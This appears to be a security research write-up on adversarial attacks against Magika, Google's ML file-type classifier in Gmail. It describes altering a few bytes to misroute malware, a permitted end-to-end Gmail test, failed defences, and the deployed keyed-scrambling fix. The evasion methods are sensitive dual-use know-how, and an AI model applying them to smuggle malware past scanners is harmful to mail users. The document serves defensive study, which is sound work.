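The first test did not require the altered files to still open. Changing fewer than three bytes was enough to make Magika misclassify more than half of the files, and changing five was enough for 90%. Five bytes are a millionth of a 5 MB file but 0.3% of what Magika reads. The attacker can ignore the rest of the file because Magika never reads it.

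The researchers then required the altered files to remain valid. Most formats have places, such as comments, where an attacker can change bytes without affecting what the file does. The attack was limited to such places in seven common formats, including PDF, Word and JavaScript. It succeeded 90% of the time with 13 bytes and every time with more. Office files needed the most changes.

These figures measure success against the model, not against Gmail. If Magika confuses two kinds of Office document, for example, Gmail may send both to the same scanner anyway. The researchers confirmed that the malware still worked for the files in their Gmail demonstration, but did not confirm this for the other files. Changing only unused bytes makes damage less likely, but the Android tests described earlier show why researchers should still check.

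For the end-to-end test, the researchers got permission from the Gmail team and sent files only to accounts they controlled. Gmail blocks any attachment whose name ends in ".exe", and it appears to send any file ending in ".pdf" to the PDF scanner, regardless of how Magika classifies it. The researchers therefore removed the extension from a malicious PDF. They had chosen one that popular antivirus products didn't recognise, so that the first scan wouldn't stop it. They also altered the file to mislead both Magika and the older file-type tools. Gmail delivered it, and it opened normally on Ubuntu Linux.

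One delivered file shows that the attack was possible, but it doesn't give a success rate for the whole product. The missing extension also makes the attack less useful. Windows normally uses the extension to choose which program opens a file, so many recipients would have to add ".pdf" themselves, and some would be suspicious of a file without an extension. The test therefore gives no strong reason to change the first rating.

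### Five defences that fell short

Google could keep publishing Magika if the production version differed enough that attacks built on public information no longer worked. The researchers tested several ways to make it different, each time assuming that the attacker knew the method but not the secret settings, and could train substitute models on similar files.

| Defence | One substitute model | Many substitute models | Effect on accuracy |
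|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain from a new random start | 35% success at 10 bytes | Nearly as good as full access | Little or none |
| Use a different network design | Lower success than with the same design | Success rises with number and variety | Little or none |
| Read bytes from secret positions | Much lower success | Over 90% success | Little or none |
| Separate the two models' gradients | Lower success | Far fewer bytes needed | Little or none |

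An attacker who trains several substitutes can search for changes that fool all of them, and these changes usually fool the retrained model too. The first defence looks effective when the attacker uses only one substitute, because the same attack succeeds at least 90% of the time with ten bytes when the attacker has full access.

Secret positions have a similar weakness, because the attacker doesn't have to guess them exactly. Slices that start at nearby positions contain mostly the same bytes. The defender moved each of the three slices by up to a few hundred bytes, and the attacker trained up to 4,096 substitute models with different guesses. The attacker can also narrow down the positions by sending test files to the real system, which reduces the number of substitutes needed. *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems* (2023) found that an extra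 processing step in front of a model can make query attacks up to seven times less effective, but that this protection shrinks once the attacker has worked out what the step does.

The fourth defence comes from Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2022), in *Publishing Efficient On-device Models Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*. They found that publishing a small version of a private model can make the private one up to 100 times more vulnerable, and that the danger grows with the similarity between the two. Their remedy is to train the public model further so that it stays accurate while its gradients point in different directions from the private model's. With $g_{\text{pub}}$ and $g_{\text{priv}}$ for the two models' gradients on the same input, the version tested on Magika minimises

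$$L_{\text{pub}}+\lambda\cos(g_{\text{pub}},g_{\text{priv}}).$$

$L_{\text{pub}}$ is the public model's ordinary loss, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the separation gets. If the private model's gradient for two bytes is (3, 4), a public gradient of (6, 8) has a cosine of 1 with it and points in exactly the direction the attacker needs. A public gradient of (4, −3) has a cosine of 0 and gives no useful direction. The attacker can get around this by running the same training many times and attacking all the resulting models together. Google would also have had difficulty because people had already downloaded the original weights.

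The fifth defence, adversarial training, protected against changes of about the size used in training, but attacks with larger changes succeeded almost every time. It also reduced accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97% when the model trained on 10-byte attacks, and to below 90% when it trained on 15-byte attacks. A loss of two percentage points would mean about 2 billion more mistakes for every 100 billion files, if Gmail's files resembled the test set.

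This test probably doesn't show adversarial training at its best, because the researchers generated the training attacks against the fixed public model. The standard method, which attacks the model as it trains, might have produced a more robust model, though it could still have reduced accuracy too much.

### Scrambling the input with a secret key

The defence that Google deployed scrambles the 1,536 bytes with a secret key before the model reads them. It uses one round of AES, a standard cipher that normally has at least ten rounds. The model has to be trained on files scrambled with the same key, so adding a key to an existing model without retraining it wouldn't work.

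AES divides the input into 16-byte blocks, 96 in this case. An ordinary round replaces each byte using a fixed table, rearranges the bytes, mixes them in groups of four and combines the result with key material. Changing one byte of the input changes four of the 16 output bytes after one round, and all 16 after two.

The model can still recognise file types because the key stays the same. PDFs usually start with the same few characters, so their scrambled versions also start alike. If the first blocks of two PDFs differ only in one digit of the version number, 12 of the 16 scrambled bytes still match after one ordinary round, but none do after two. This probably explains why accuracy fell sharply when the researchers used more rounds. Accuracy also fell when they made each block depend on the one before it, since the same characters then look different from file to file.

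Scrambling disrupts transfer because the attacker's substitutes use different keys from Gmail's. A changed byte might produce a pattern that a substitute associates with ZIP files, but under Gmail's key the same change produces a different pattern, which may not affect Gmail's model. The attacker can't cover the possible keys as they could cover the possible secret positions, because there are far too many keys for a random guess to be close to the right one.

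One round of AES would be too weak to keep a message secret, because anyone who had a few original blocks and their scrambled versions could work out the key. But Gmail's attackers never see the scrambled bytes, only what happens to the attachment.

To test the defence, the researchers trained 512 substitutes with different keys and looked for changes that fooled all of them. When they changed 50 bytes, the attack succeeded 20% of the time. One round had little effect on accuracy and added less than a microsecond per file.

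The original Magika took nearly seven days to train on one graphics card. Training 512 such models would take almost ten years on one card and cost about $42,000 at an assumed price of 50 cents an hour. The cost could be far lower, because Magika was already very accurate after a few of its 30 passes through the training data. A criminal group could afford even the higher amount, but the attack usually fails.

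Other researchers had used secret keys in this way before. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018) put a keyed transformation in front of a classifier, and *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) scrambled images block by block. *Sitatapatra* (Shumailov, Gao and colleagues, 2019) used keys to make networks differ from one another, and could typically trace a detected attack to the device the attacker had used to develop it.

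The researchers suspect that this defence works because different file types have very different patterns, which remain distinct after scrambling. They don't know whether it would work on tasks with subtler patterns, where scrambling might destroy details that the model needs.

### What the key doesn't protect against

An attacker who obtains the key and the private weights regains full access. Google could then change the key, but it would have to train a new model.

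Attackers can also skip the substitutes and test altered files on Gmail itself, by sending them to their own accounts and seeing which ones arrive. In the researchers' tests, attacking the protected model directly worked better than transfer. The key does not limit such attempts, so Gmail still needs to watch for repeated probing.

The 50-byte limit is only a way to compare defences, and most common binary formats have room for more than 1,000 changed bytes near the start of the file. The researchers could mislead even the protected model by changing many bytes at random. Some of the 20% success rate may therefore come from ordinary mistakes on heavily altered files rather than from transfer.

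An attacker's chance of success can also exceed 20% if they can try again. If each new version of a file had an independent 20% chance, five versions would give a 67% chance of at least one success. The attempts probably aren't independent, since some files may fail in every version, but an attacker with many malicious files can use whichever one succeeds.

The test covered attackers who start from the public version of Magika or train similar models. The researchers don't rule out that attacks built on unrelated models could transfer.

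### Rating the risk again

The impact grade stays at 4, because a malicious file that gets through does as much damage as before. Under the test conditions, the success rate at 50 bytes fell about fivefold, from nearly 100% to 20%. Fewer attackers will probably try now that they have to train many models or probe Gmail directly. Together, these changes might make successful campaigns ten times rarer, which lowers the likelihood by one grade.

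The second row of the table covers any method of disguising a file's type, including polyglots. It is based on a guess that ten such campaigns succeed each year.

| Event | Before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Altered bytes mislead Magika, and users get infected | 3 × 4 = 12, medium | 2 × 4 = 8, medium |
| Any disguise of the file type leads to infections | 4 × 4 = 16, high | 4 × 4 = 16, high |

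The fix is worth having because it costs almost nothing to run, but it barely reduces the larger risk. Further spending should probably go towards stopping the other disguises. For example, Koch and colleagues built a polyglot detector and a tool that removes everything except the picture from an image file. The tool cleaned all the image polyglots they tested.

The operator could also look for files that Magika and the older tools classify differently, or send files of uncertain type to several scanners. Either measure would help against both altered bytes and polyglots. To estimate how often files are misrouted, the operator could run every specialised scanner on a random sample. Sampling one file in 100,000 would give a million files for every 100 billion.

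### Raising the attacker's cost

The researchers wanted to make attacks on Magika difficult enough that it would no longer be the weakest part of the system, not to make it immune to adversarial examples. The keyed model would probably look little better than the original by the usual academic standard, which gives the attacker full access. Google can reasonably use a weaker standard because it runs the model on its own servers and can keep a key secret. A company that ships its model inside a product would find it much harder to keep the key secret.

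Publishing the production weights made the attack easier, but publishing Magika also helped outside researchers study it. With a separate keyed model, Google can keep releasing the public version without giving attackers a copy of the one Gmail uses.

Other organisations that use Magika to route suspicious files don't get this protection automatically. Google's *Announcing Magika 1.0* (2025) reports over a million downloads a month and support for more than 200 file types, but doesn't discuss adversarial attacks. An organisation that relies on the public weights is in much the same position as Gmail before the fix. The researchers released the code for their defence but not the training data, so anyone reproducing the defence must collect their own files and train a model with their own key.
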